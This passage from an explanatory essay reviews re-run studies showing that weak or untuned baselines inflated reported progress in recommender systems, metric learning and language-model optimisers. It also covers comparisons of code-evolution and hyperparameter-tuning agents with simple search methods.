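Researchers in document retrieval face the same incentives. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 seminar where Norbert Fuhr argued that the top venues accept only papers that show improvements. He proposed that reviewers judge a paper on its hypotheses and methods before they see any results. Reporting bias makes literature surveys harder to interpret because they can include only the comparisons that researchers chose to publish.

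### Reading scores and re-running methods

A survey can show how often researchers use weak baselines, but not how a particular method would compare with a well-tuned one. DRMM was the only one of the five neural models to improve significantly on the tuned search, yet it would have looked unpromising from its published numbers alone. Its original baseline was close to the TREC median, and its reported score of 0.279 was lower than what RM3 reaches with default settings.

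Finding this out requires running the methods again, as other researchers have done for recommender systems. The published claims give little indication of which results will hold up. Two of the articles whose experiments McGreivy and Hakim re-ran each reported a neural network up to a thousand times faster than a standard solver. Against a stronger baseline, one network was still seven times faster and the other was ten times slower.

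## Re-running published methods against tuned simple ones: recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what each person will choose next, such as a film, a song or a product, from what that person and many others have chosen before. Researchers test a system by hiding some of those choices and checking how well it predicts them. In one version, the system ranks items and scores well if the hidden choices come near the top. In another, it predicts how many stars a person gave each film. Several groups have re-run published methods on the original data and compared them with older, simpler methods that they tuned themselves.

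Nearest-neighbour methods date from the 1990s. The item-based version treats two films as similar if many of the same people chose both, and recommends films similar to those a person already likes. If a people chose the first film, b people chose the second and c people chose both, a common measure is:

similarity = c / (√(a × b) + h)

The hyperparameter h, called the shrink term, reduces the similarity of films few people have seen. Suppose the same two people are the only viewers of two obscure films. With h at 0, the films have the maximum similarity, 2/2 = 1. With h at 100, their similarity is 2/102, or about 0.02. For two popular films with 1,000 viewers each and 600 in common, the same change only reduces the similarity from 0.60 to 0.55. An untuned nearest-neighbour method may therefore recommend obscure films on almost no evidence.

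Matrix factorisation gives each person and each item a list of numbers, called an embedding. To predict how much a person will like an item, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which is called taking the dot product. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions fit the known choices. Whoever trains the model has to choose how long the lists are and how strongly to penalise large numbers in them. The penalty keeps the model from memorising its training data.

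### Neural networks against nearest neighbours

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural network for ranking items. If the code or data was missing, they wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days for a reply. They could reproduce only seven of the 18 with reasonable effort.

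"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" ran each neural method with the settings its developers had reported as best, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to a simple one. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%, but was not consistently better than SLIM, a linear method from 2011.

One of the six, CMN, had originally beaten a nearest-neighbour method with no shrink term. Tuned simple methods did better than CMN on two of its three datasets. On the third, CMN put the hidden item in its top five 42% of the time, while a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone, did so 54% of the time.

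Another, SpectralCF, found 50% more of the hidden items than the best simple method on the split between training and test data that its developers had shared. But popular items were far more common in that test data than they would be in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, as the SpectralCF paper described, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the hidden items in its top 20, compared with 18.5% for the popularity list and 29.1% for the best simple method. The developers did not explain the difference when asked.

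### How a weak baseline spreads

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to six conferences and 26 papers, 12 of which had a reproducible set-up. In eight of the 12 cases, simple methods such as nearest neighbours beat the neural network. When the comparison also included matrix factorisation and linear methods, only one network was clearly better than the older methods, and only on one dataset.

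They also traced which papers had used which earlier methods as baselines. A network called CDL, from 2015, recommended scientific articles using both their content and readers' past choices. Two years later the developers of a newer network, CVAE, used CDL as their main baseline and beat it. The re-run confirmed this. On one dataset, CDL's top 50 recommendations contained 5.8% of the hidden articles and CVAE's contained 8.1%, an improvement of more than a third. A nearest-neighbour method that compared only the articles' content found 19.9%. (Both networks did beat the simple methods on one very sparse dataset, which left a single choice per reader for training.)

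The CVAE paper accurately reported an advance over CDL, but CDL had become a standard baseline without ever being compared with a strong simple method. Researchers who compare a new network only with recent networks inherit any weakness in how the first of those networks was tested. The most influential example is neural collaborative filtering, from 2017, which most of the later neural papers used as a baseline. Two simple methods based on random walks between users and items often did well in the re-runs, but hardly anyone had used them as baselines.

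Training the 2017 network once on a dataset of a million film ratings took four hours, whereas a linear method called EASE took 12 seconds and was more accurate. Tuning a slow baseline properly may take weeks, so researchers are tempted to copy its settings from an earlier paper, even one that used different data.

The papers had other faults that favoured the new methods. In seven of the 12 cases, the code showed that the developers had used the test data to decide when to stop training or which point in training to report. Researchers could also choose among many datasets and measures. If a method that is no better than its baseline is tested on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing better on at least one.

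### An old method on MovieLens 10M

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) describes a case where researchers largely followed good practice and still got the baselines wrong, so better research habits alone may not prevent these errors. The case involves MovieLens 10M, a public set of ten million film ratings. Researchers usually train on a random 90% of the ratings, predict the rest, and report the root mean square error (RMSE). This is the typical size of the error in stars, with extra weight on large errors, so a lower score is better.

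Over five years, papers at leading conferences had reported steady progress on this data. Rendle and colleagues noticed that the baseline scores didn't make sense. Two of the baselines were essentially the same form of matrix factorisation under different names, yet one had an RMSE of 0.8256 and the other 0.803. On similar data from Netflix, a Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible embeddings instead of settling on one, had done better than other ways of training the same model. On this data its RMSE was 0.8197, which is worse than 0.803. Rendle and colleagues therefore ran the old methods again.

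| Method | Reported RMSE | RMSE when re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix factorisation | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| LLORMA, a new method from 2013 | 0.7815 | not re-run |
| MRMA, the best new method, from 2017 | 0.7634 | not re-run |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation with older refinements | none | 0.7485 |

MRMA seemed to beat Bayesian matrix factorisation by 0.0563, but a better setup of the older method improved its result by 0.0564. The whole apparent advance therefore came from how the baseline had been set up. The remaining difference of 0.0001 is too small to be meaningful, so it is fairer to call the two methods tied.

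The clear win came from refinements dating from about a decade earlier, which took account of when people rated films and which films they had rated. These lowered the error by a further 0.015, nearly as much as the new methods had lowered it between 2013 and 2017. As in the Netflix contest, the refined models were told which films each person had rated in the test data, but not the ratings. Removing that information made the scores slightly worse.

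An AI agent with 0.8197 as its reference score could have matched years of published progress by setting up a method from 2008 well.

The earlier papers used public data, described their test clearly and searched for good hyperparameters. Many also reported standard deviations small enough to make their gains statistically significant. Rendle and colleagues argue that none of this shows whether a baseline is well set up, because a poor set-up can give nearly the same bad score every time. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian method, but its error for that method was too high by more than a hundred times that amount.

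Standard matrix factorisation didn't need a large tuning budget either. Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of learning rate and penalty, but they took the ranges from settings that had worked on the Netflix data. They suspect that researchers without such experience search the wrong ranges, or overlook choices that experts make but don't think to mention. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might also improve the newer methods.

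### The Netflix Prize

Netflix ran a public contest with a prize for the first team to reduce the RMSE of its own recommender, 0.9514, by 10%. Reaching that target took about three years, and the winning entry, which combined hundreds of models, scored 0.8554.

Many teams in the contest worked on plain matrix factorisation. An early version that caught the other teams' attention had an error of 0.93 on the validation data, equivalent to about 0.923 on the public test. Others kept adjusting the same basic method until its error reached 0.8985. That improvement of about 0.025 is more than twice what the leading teams gained in the year from 2007 to 2008, when the lowest error fell from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

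Rendle and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Netflix Prize contestants gained from any reduction in error, even if they achieved it by setting up a known method better. Academic reviewers look for novelty, so a researcher who spends months improving an old baseline may have nothing to publish. MovieLens 10M was as standardised as the Netflix data, but researchers had little reason to improve its baselines.

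The methods that had worked best on the Netflix data during the contest also worked best on MovieLens 10M a decade later. Rendle and colleagues therefore propose that researchers compare their methods with scores from baselines that a whole community has tuned on shared benchmarks, instead of running every baseline themselves.

### Replacing the dot product

*Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2017) argued that the dot product was too simple and limited matrix factorisation. It proposed replacing the dot product with a small neural network that learns how to combine the two embeddings. In principle, such a network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so it seemed bound to do at least as well.

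*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the original neural collaborative filtering experiments with the same data splits and scoring code. In each test, the system ranked one hidden choice among 100 random items and scored a hit if the hidden choice came in the top ten. A carefully tuned dot product had a hit rate of 72.9% on a million film ratings and 89.0% on data from Pinterest, a site for saving images. The best neural version had hit rates of 70.9% and 87.8% in a re-run by Ferrari Dacrema's group.

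The 2017 paper had reported about 73% for the neural version on the film data, which would make the two methods equal there. But the developers had used the test data to pick the best point in training, so their figure was probably too high.

Rendle and colleagues also tested whether a neural network could learn the dot product from artificial examples. Only a large network trained on a lot of data learned it accurately. A more flexible method can therefore do worse than a simpler one if it must learn something that the simpler one has built in. Rendle and colleagues allow that better tuning or different data might still help the neural version.

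Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) responded with a theoretical analysis in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*. They found that very large versions of the two methods can express similar things, and that which one generalises better depends on the setting, such as whether the system must handle cases that were not in its training data. This counts against a general rule that the dot product is superior, but it does not restore the 2017 paper's evidence for the neural version.

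### Any method can win

In *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) examined how much a researcher could gain by tuning only the new method. They ran each of seven neural methods twice on three datasets, once with tuned settings and once with settings picked arbitrarily from the usual ranges. They scored the top ten recommendations from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant items nearer the top.

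| | Films | Music | Epinions (trust between users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned neural method | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Worst tuned neural method | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Best untuned neural method | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| List of the most popular items | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| EASE, tuned | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.164 |

On every dataset, the worst method with tuning beat the best method without it. The developers of any of the seven methods could have announced a new state of the art by tuning only their own. Even after tuning, the worst method did worse than the popularity list on all three datasets, and EASE, which has only one setting to tune, beat all the neural methods. Neither result would have appeared in a paper that compared only neural networks.

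The experiment exaggerates the likely effect, because most researchers would start from a method's default or published settings, which are probably better than arbitrary ones. To see how researchers handle baselines in practice, Shehzad and Jannach read 21 papers from five leading conferences in 2022. Only two fully documented the tuning of both the new method and the baselines, and six gave no information about tuning the baselines. None of the working code repositories included the baselines. Shehzad and Jannach point out that missing documentation doesn't prove that nobody tuned the baselines, and they admit to similar gaps in their own earlier papers.

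### Replies and the value of offline accuracy

Few of the researchers whose methods were re-run defended their results to the people checking them. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues got no reply about ten of the 14 papers they classed as non-reproducible in the longer study. Two teams sent unpublished code, and the developers of a network called NeuRec tried to help work out why their published scores could not be reproduced, but nobody found the cause.

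All of these comparisons are offline tests, which use records of past choices, and a system that predicts those choices better may not be more useful to people. A recommender that suggests films somebody would have watched anyway gets a high score but adds little. People also choose mostly from what they have been shown, so the records partly reflect whatever system was in use at the time. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues acknowledge the limits of offline tests and cite several studies in which higher offline accuracy did not lead to recommendations that users liked better.

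The objection is no defence of the neural papers, since their evidence was offline accuracy. But it does limit what can be concluded from the simple methods' wins. Shehzad and Jannach mention a 2020 comparison by Kouki and colleagues, on recommendations for home-improvement shoppers, after which complex models were chosen over simpler ones for production. Nearest neighbours may beat a neural network on a million old film ratings and still be the worse choice for a company with far more data.

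### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent re-runs have found similar problems. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined networks that try to infer a person's purpose, such as buying a present or just browsing. Of 13 recent papers in highly ranked conferences and journals, five (38%) had code that the researchers could run, compared with 39% in the 2019 study. For each of these five networks, at least one tuned traditional method performed better.

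They also found that papers reused settings from earlier ones. The DGCF paper copied the "optimal" settings for three baselines from an earlier paper by the same team, which had fixed the embedding length at 64 without tuning it. The KGIN paper used a length of 64 for every method "for a fair comparison", but this favours whichever methods happen to work well at that length.

A worse flaw in one of KGIN's datasets was that training data had leaked into the test data for 17,290 of its 23,566 users. On a corrected version, many of the traditional methods beat KGIN.

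Some newer generative recommenders use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) re-examined these recommenders. According to the 2026 version of the study, well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat even the scores that the diffusion papers originally reported. The study also questions whether diffusion suits the task, since a recommender has to find the few items a person will want, not produce varied new data.

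Other generative recommenders work more like language models. They give each item a short code based on its content, called a semantic ID, and predict a person's next choice by generating its code one piece at a time. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* that earlier studies used different data, models and training methods, so nobody could tell which reported gains came from the codes. When they tested different code designs under the same conditions, no design was best on every dataset, and longer codes or larger models did not always help.

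It is still unknown whether a tuned simple method would beat generative systems, the newest group of methods. Chen and colleagues compared eleven of them with one conventional system, itself a neural network, and included no nearest-neighbour or linear method. They also mostly kept the settings from the original papers.

Researchers have become aware of the problem faster than they have changed their practice. RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, has a track for reproducibility papers. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews the 51 papers that the track accepted from 2020 to 2025, and concludes that they have improved transparency and documentation but have tended to reinforce existing ways of testing rather than challenge them.

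### Weaknesses of the re-runs

Critics chose which papers to re-run. The larger studies guarded against cherry-picking by searching whole conferences or databases under fixed rules, but those rules covered only neural-network papers with working code, so the 11 losses out of 12 don't give a rate for the whole field. A few researchers also did most of this work. Jannach co-wrote five of the studies described here, and Rendle three.

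Most of the studies compared each network with several simple methods and counted the network as beaten if any of them did better. The best of six or more baselines has an advantage over a single network, so some of the narrow losses may be luck, but luck can't explain a result like 19.9% against 8.1%.

Researchers' expertise can favour old methods as well as new ones. Koren, who worked on the MovieLens study, had helped to invent several of the refinements that scored so well in it, and Rendle had written the software that ran them. The older methods' scores therefore show what those methods can do when experts run them, but the newer methods were not re-run in this way.

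The critics' own baselines can also be too weak. Ferrari Dacrema's group included iALS, a form of matrix factorisation that Koren co-invented in 2008, among its baselines and reported a hit rate of 71.1% for it on the million film ratings. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues reproduced that result in *Reenvisioning Collaborative Filtering vs Matrix Factorization* (2021). Rendle, Zhang and colleagues then tuned iALS by hand and got 73.0% in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021), so the score that the two earlier groups had agreed on was too low.

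The difference was much larger on a dataset of songs. An earlier paper had reported that the top 20 recommendations from iALS contained 21.1% of the hidden songs, compared with 26.6% for Mult-VAE, the network that had done best in the 2019 re-runs. With hand tuning, iALS reached 30.9%. It used embeddings 8,192 numbers long, though even a length of 256 beat the old score. On a larger set of film ratings, the tuned iALS only tied with Mult-VAE, and a newer network, RecVAE, beat both. Rendle and colleagues note that most of the best scores on these two datasets came from the inventors of the methods, and expect that all the scores, including their own, could still improve.

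A faulty copy of a method can make the method look worse than it is. Shehzad and Jannach left out three networks because the versions in a public software library scored about ten times lower than the original papers had reported. Using the developers' own code avoids that problem, but the method may still score too low if its settings are poor. When Shehzad and colleagues ran DGCF with its developers' settings, it found 13.3% of the hidden items on one dataset, far below the 17.9% reported in the original paper. With settings that another group had found by systematic tuning, it reached 17.3%. A simple random-walk method still did better, at 18.3%, but the developers' settings had accounted for most of the gap between the two methods.

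## Equal tuning for every method: metric learning, optimisers and agent search

Most of the recommender re-runs retuned the simple methods but ran the neural networks with their developers' published settings. In a stricter design, one team runs every method on the same data with the same tuning budget, so that any remaining difference should come from the methods themselves. Researchers have done this for image search and the algorithms that train language models. More recently, they have done it for AI agents, comparing them with automated search that uses few resources.

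### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, so that images of the same class get similar embeddings. A program can then find pictures of one bird species by comparing embeddings, even if the network never saw that species in training. On CUB200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, researchers train on the first 100 species and test on the other 100. Two similar datasets cover cars and online-shop products. The usual score, Precision@1, is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

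The methods differ mainly in the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. The triplet loss, from 2006, compares an image with one of the same class and one of a different class:

penalty = max(0, distance to same − distance to different + m)

Suppose the two distances are 0.5 and 0.7. If the margin m is 0.1, the penalty is zero, so training doesn't push these images further apart. If m is 1, the penalty is 0.8, and training keeps pushing them apart even though the network can already distinguish them. The contrastive loss, also from 2006, penalises pairs of images from the same class that are too far apart and pairs from different classes that are too close.

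By 2019, papers were reporting new losses that more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many of these comparisons were unfair. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 but compared its results with those of methods that had used the older GoogleNet. With only general training on ordinary photographs and no metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on the birds and GoogleNet 41.1%. A 2019 method was trained with part of its network frozen, which added two points of accuracy according to a comment in the code, but the paper did not mention this.

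Most papers also had no validation data and reported the highest test-set accuracy from regular checks during training. Some of the measures were misleading too. A network with random weights scores about 80 out of 100 for normalised mutual information on the product images, because that dataset has so many classes. Precision@1 gives the same score to a search whose first ten results are all correct and one where only the first is. Musgrave and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, MAP@R, which gives the first search 100% and the second 10%.

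They then ran 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same pretrained network, image processing and batch size (the number of images the network processes at each step). Each method got 50 rounds of automated search for its own best settings. In each round they trained on three quarters of the training classes and validated on the remaining quarter, rotating until each quarter had been used for validation. They used the test classes only at the end, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives Precision@1 in per cent.

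| | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Best of the 12 newer methods | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

The best newer method beat the contrastive loss by less than 5% on cars and products and did not beat it on birds, although many papers had claimed improvements of more than 100%.

Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a single 2016 paper. Its code used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later authors copied the resulting scores instead of running the old losses themselves, much as the recommender papers had passed CDL from one to the next as a baseline.

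Musgrave and colleagues call the real improvements "marginal at best", which is a little too harsh. On the stricter measure, the best newer method scored 28.1 on the cars dataset, compared with 24.9 for the contrastive loss, and this difference is well outside the error margins. The top Precision@1 scores on the cars and products datasets came from CosFace and ArcFace, two losses designed for face recognition. Metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons, although nothing in them is specific to faces.

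### When identical conditions favour one method

A shared setup can still suit some methods better than others. Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images, and a method called FastAP did poorly on the bird images. When they repeated the bird experiments with batches of 256, FastAP improved a lot and matched the other methods.

The choice of network can change the ranking too. Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, had already compared 12 methods under equal conditions. On the birds, margin loss came ninth with one network and second with another. Their results for the triplet loss also differed from the later study's. It came last or close to last in their tests, and they advised researchers to stop using it as a baseline.

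They did find that the gaps between methods narrowed in the same way. On the cars dataset, published scores ranged from 49.2% for a 2016 method called lifted structure to 84.2% for DREML, which combines many small networks. Under equal conditions the two scored 65.3% and 75.9%, so a gap of 35 points shrank to 11. Lifted structure improved partly because it ran on a better network than its developers had used, and DREML scored lower partly because its embeddings were shorter.

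In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) trained a range of losses under identical conditions and also found much smaller differences than the literature suggested. Musgrave and colleagues object that neither of these other two studies dealt with tuning on the test set, and that Roth's team searched only a few values near those in the original papers. Nevertheless, three teams with different networks and tuning methods reached much the same conclusion. Roth and colleagues also reported that adding a training term to control how tightly the network compresses its embeddings reliably improved the losses that rank pairs or triplets. They invented this term themselves, so it needs the same scrutiny as the other methods, but the result suggests that the field could still improve.

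### Optimisers for language models

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights at each training step. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. Training a large model is expensive, so an optimiser that was twice as fast would be worth a great deal, and many papers have claimed to have one.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately. For each one, they changed one setting at a time, tried a range of values for it, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. They measured speed-up by how many times more text AdamW would need to reach the same result.

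| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Measured, models up to 0.5 billion parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | below 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | none of significance | not tested |

At the largest size, models trained with the faster optimisers no longer did better on standard tests of language ability. Wen and colleagues predict by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

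Researchers had often given every optimiser the same settings, which made comparisons unfair. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at each step. The optimiser Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. The developers of Soap had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

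Sophia's developers had also tuned the learning rate for AdamW. But their code did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW then works best with a much lower learning rate than usual. A fault in the shared setup can therefore weaken even a tuned baseline.

The problem is older than these optimisers. The inventors of LAMB, an earlier optimiser, claimed that it beat Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, at training the language model BERT with very large batches. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that a tuned Adam reached a training loss of 1.277, compared with 1.342 for LAMB (lower is better).

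Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the new optimisers may be the under-tuned ones in large models. Hundreds of trials on a large model are too expensive, so researchers tune small models and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows. With those rules, the optimisers Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

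Small tuning errors matter this much because a language model's loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, one of the lower estimates, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change in compute of about 2/0.05, or 40%. Slightly wrong settings could therefore erase an optimiser's real 1.4-fold compute advantage.

Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings too, using curves fitted to the smaller models. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters showed that the extrapolation was very accurate, but they ran this check only for AdamW. Their claim that the speed-up shrinks is therefore less secure than their claim that it never reached 2. Qiu and colleagues also found a speed-up of 1.4, which supports the second claim. Some developers evidently find the gain worthwhile, since they trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with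 a variant of Muon.

### Repeated sampling against an evolutionary search

Several AI systems search for better programs by a process modelled on evolution. A language model writes a program, the system scores it, and the model modifies or combines the programs that did well. The best known is AlphaEvolve, whose announced results include improved bounds on several mathematical problems. Its developers have not released it, but ShinkaEvolve is a similar system with public code.

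Code-evolution systems have many parts, and their developers had seldom checked whether the parts were needed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first method sends a language model the same request about 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second generates 20 programs per round for ten rounds, then starts afresh. After the first round, its prompts include three random earlier programs that ran without errors. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search. All three methods had $20 of model use per problem and used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

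Repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. The method with rounds won on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve was therefore somewhat better than repeated sampling and about level with the method with rounds.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a few of these outcomes could easily change on a second run. They don't seem to have handicapped it. They adjusted some of its settings because it was not competitive with the simple methods at its defaults, and its lead developer helped with the runs. The simple methods also did well on other kinds of task. On ten Kaggle competitions, the method with rounds beat AIDE, an agent built for such contests, on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard scheduling and routing-type problems, where every method could write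 50 programs.

### Hints, formulations and repeated tests

One of the nine problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for it gives the best known total, suggests circles of different sizes, and recommends particular software for the calculation. ShinkaEvolve found its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that only described the task.

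Six runs are too few to be sure that the hints helped. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three hinted runs would be among the successes one time in five. Differences in prompts could still distort comparisons, because developers often test their own system with one prompt and compare its results with those a rival published using a different prompt.

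Using the same prompt for every method isn't automatically fair either. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to the two simple methods, both did slightly worse than with no hints. They suspect somebody wrote the hints after seeing the mistakes ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make.

How a person sets up a problem can matter more than the search method. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the goal is to find a function that minimises a certain quantity. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods also reached 0.3521. All of them built the function from the first four terms of a series. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all reached 0.3482, a far larger improvement than any search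 had made with four terms.

The third influence was luck in testing. The systems designed scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of language model calls for answering a question, and tested them on a school mathematics competition. Each scaffold answered 30 questions three times, and each system kept the one that scored highest. On the next year's questions, the winning scaffolds scored over ten percentage points lower. A simple human-written scaffold, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, scored only about five points lower.

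Gideoni and colleagues then tested the chosen scaffolds ten times per question instead of three. The scaffolds' scores on the original questions fell as well, so the systems had picked them partly for lucky scores, as expected when choosing the best of several tries. The apparent lead of repeated sampling over ShinkaEvolve also vanished, with a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold having a 49% chance of beating a run of the one from repeated sampling.

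Re-testing the best candidates improved the search itself. Testing every candidate many times would take too much compute, so Gideoni and colleagues tested all of them briefly and then re-tested only the top fifth. With this change and the same search method, repeated sampling found a scaffold that still performed well on the new questions, about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. In all three cases the gain came from something a person had supplied, so counting that gain as the agent's work in a benchmark overstates how much of the research the agent did.

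### Autoresearch and 24 hours of tuning

Autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's code-editing agent, applies the same idea to AI development. It works on a language model with about 50 million parameters, which trains for five minutes after each edit. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

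The agent may change anything in the training code, including the design of the network. But the code also has ordinary settings, such as learning rates, batch sizes and the number of layers, and software for tuning such settings has existed for well over a decade. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) therefore picked out 14 of these settings automatically and let several classical algorithms tune them.

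The best of these was TPE, which sorts past trials into good and bad and proposes settings that are more common among the good. Another, CMA-ES, keeps a running estimate of where the best settings lie and how they depend on each other, and draws its next trial from that region. Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of training on one GPU, enough for about 300 trials, and ran each with three seeds. The table's last column rescales the scores so that the default settings get 0 and TPE gets 1.

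| Method | Bits per byte | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | about 0.991 | 0 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 0.26 |
| Code-editing agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 0.68 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 0.88 |
| Code-editing agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 0.99 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 1 |
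| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 1.20 |

Compared only with the default settings, the Opus agent made steady progress on a real training program. TPE made the same progress without understanding any of the code. An improvement of this size can therefore come from changing settings alone, though the agent may also have made other kinds of edits.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the Opus agent comes close to the best classical method but still loses to it, but their results don't show that it loses. The difference between Opus and TPE is 0.0002. With three seeds each, the standard error of that difference is √((0.0019² + 0.0027²)/3), or about 0.0019, which is nearly ten times as large, so we can't tell which is better. Opus did clearly beat random search, by about five standard errors, but random search is the weaker control because more than half of its trials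 ran out of memory and crashed.

The hybrid has the best score. It runs CMA-ES, but on 30% of the trials it passes the algorithm's current estimates to a language model, which may propose a different configuration. In one trial the model replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern that uses less memory. CMA-ES has no information about hardware or memory use. The hybrid's lead over TPE is a little more than two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds.

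Whether the hybrid needs a strong model is less clear. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model used on 10% of the trials, it reached 0.9744, almost the same as with Opus. That result comes from only two seeds and was the best of the five proportions Ferreira and colleagues tried, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the hybrid works with the small model.

Two features of the experiment could bias the comparison in opposite directions. The 24 hours exclude the time the language models spent thinking, which favours the agents. But a person set the range for each of the 14 settings, which favours the classical methods, because choosing sensible ranges takes some knowledge of how such models train. The searches for mathematical bounds similarly started with a formulation that a person had chosen.

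### Few trials or many

With only a handful of trials, agents do much better than classical methods. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each method five attempts to adjust the settings of each of 30 machine-learning projects with public code. A score of 0 matches the project's starting settings and 1 matches its published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305, while the classical methods, random search and TPE, averaged −0.034 and −0.113.

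The scoring rule exaggerates the difference because it counts the result of the fifth trial, even if an earlier one was better. A random search's fifth trial is on average no better than its first, and anyone using random search would keep the best of the five. TPE has very little data to work with after four or five results. The agents also had the logs and a task description, which the classical methods could not use.

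Some of the agents' advantage is probably real, though. A model that has read thousands of papers can make a sensible first guess, which helps a lot when there are five trials and much less when there are 300. In the trial-by-trial results, Sonnet made much of its gain in the first two adjustments. When Huai and colleagues withheld trial results from another model, Qwen3-32B, its average fell from 0.148 to 0.052, so it had also been learning from those results. Large models cost too much to train hundreds of times, so the case with few trials may be closer to what AI developers face.

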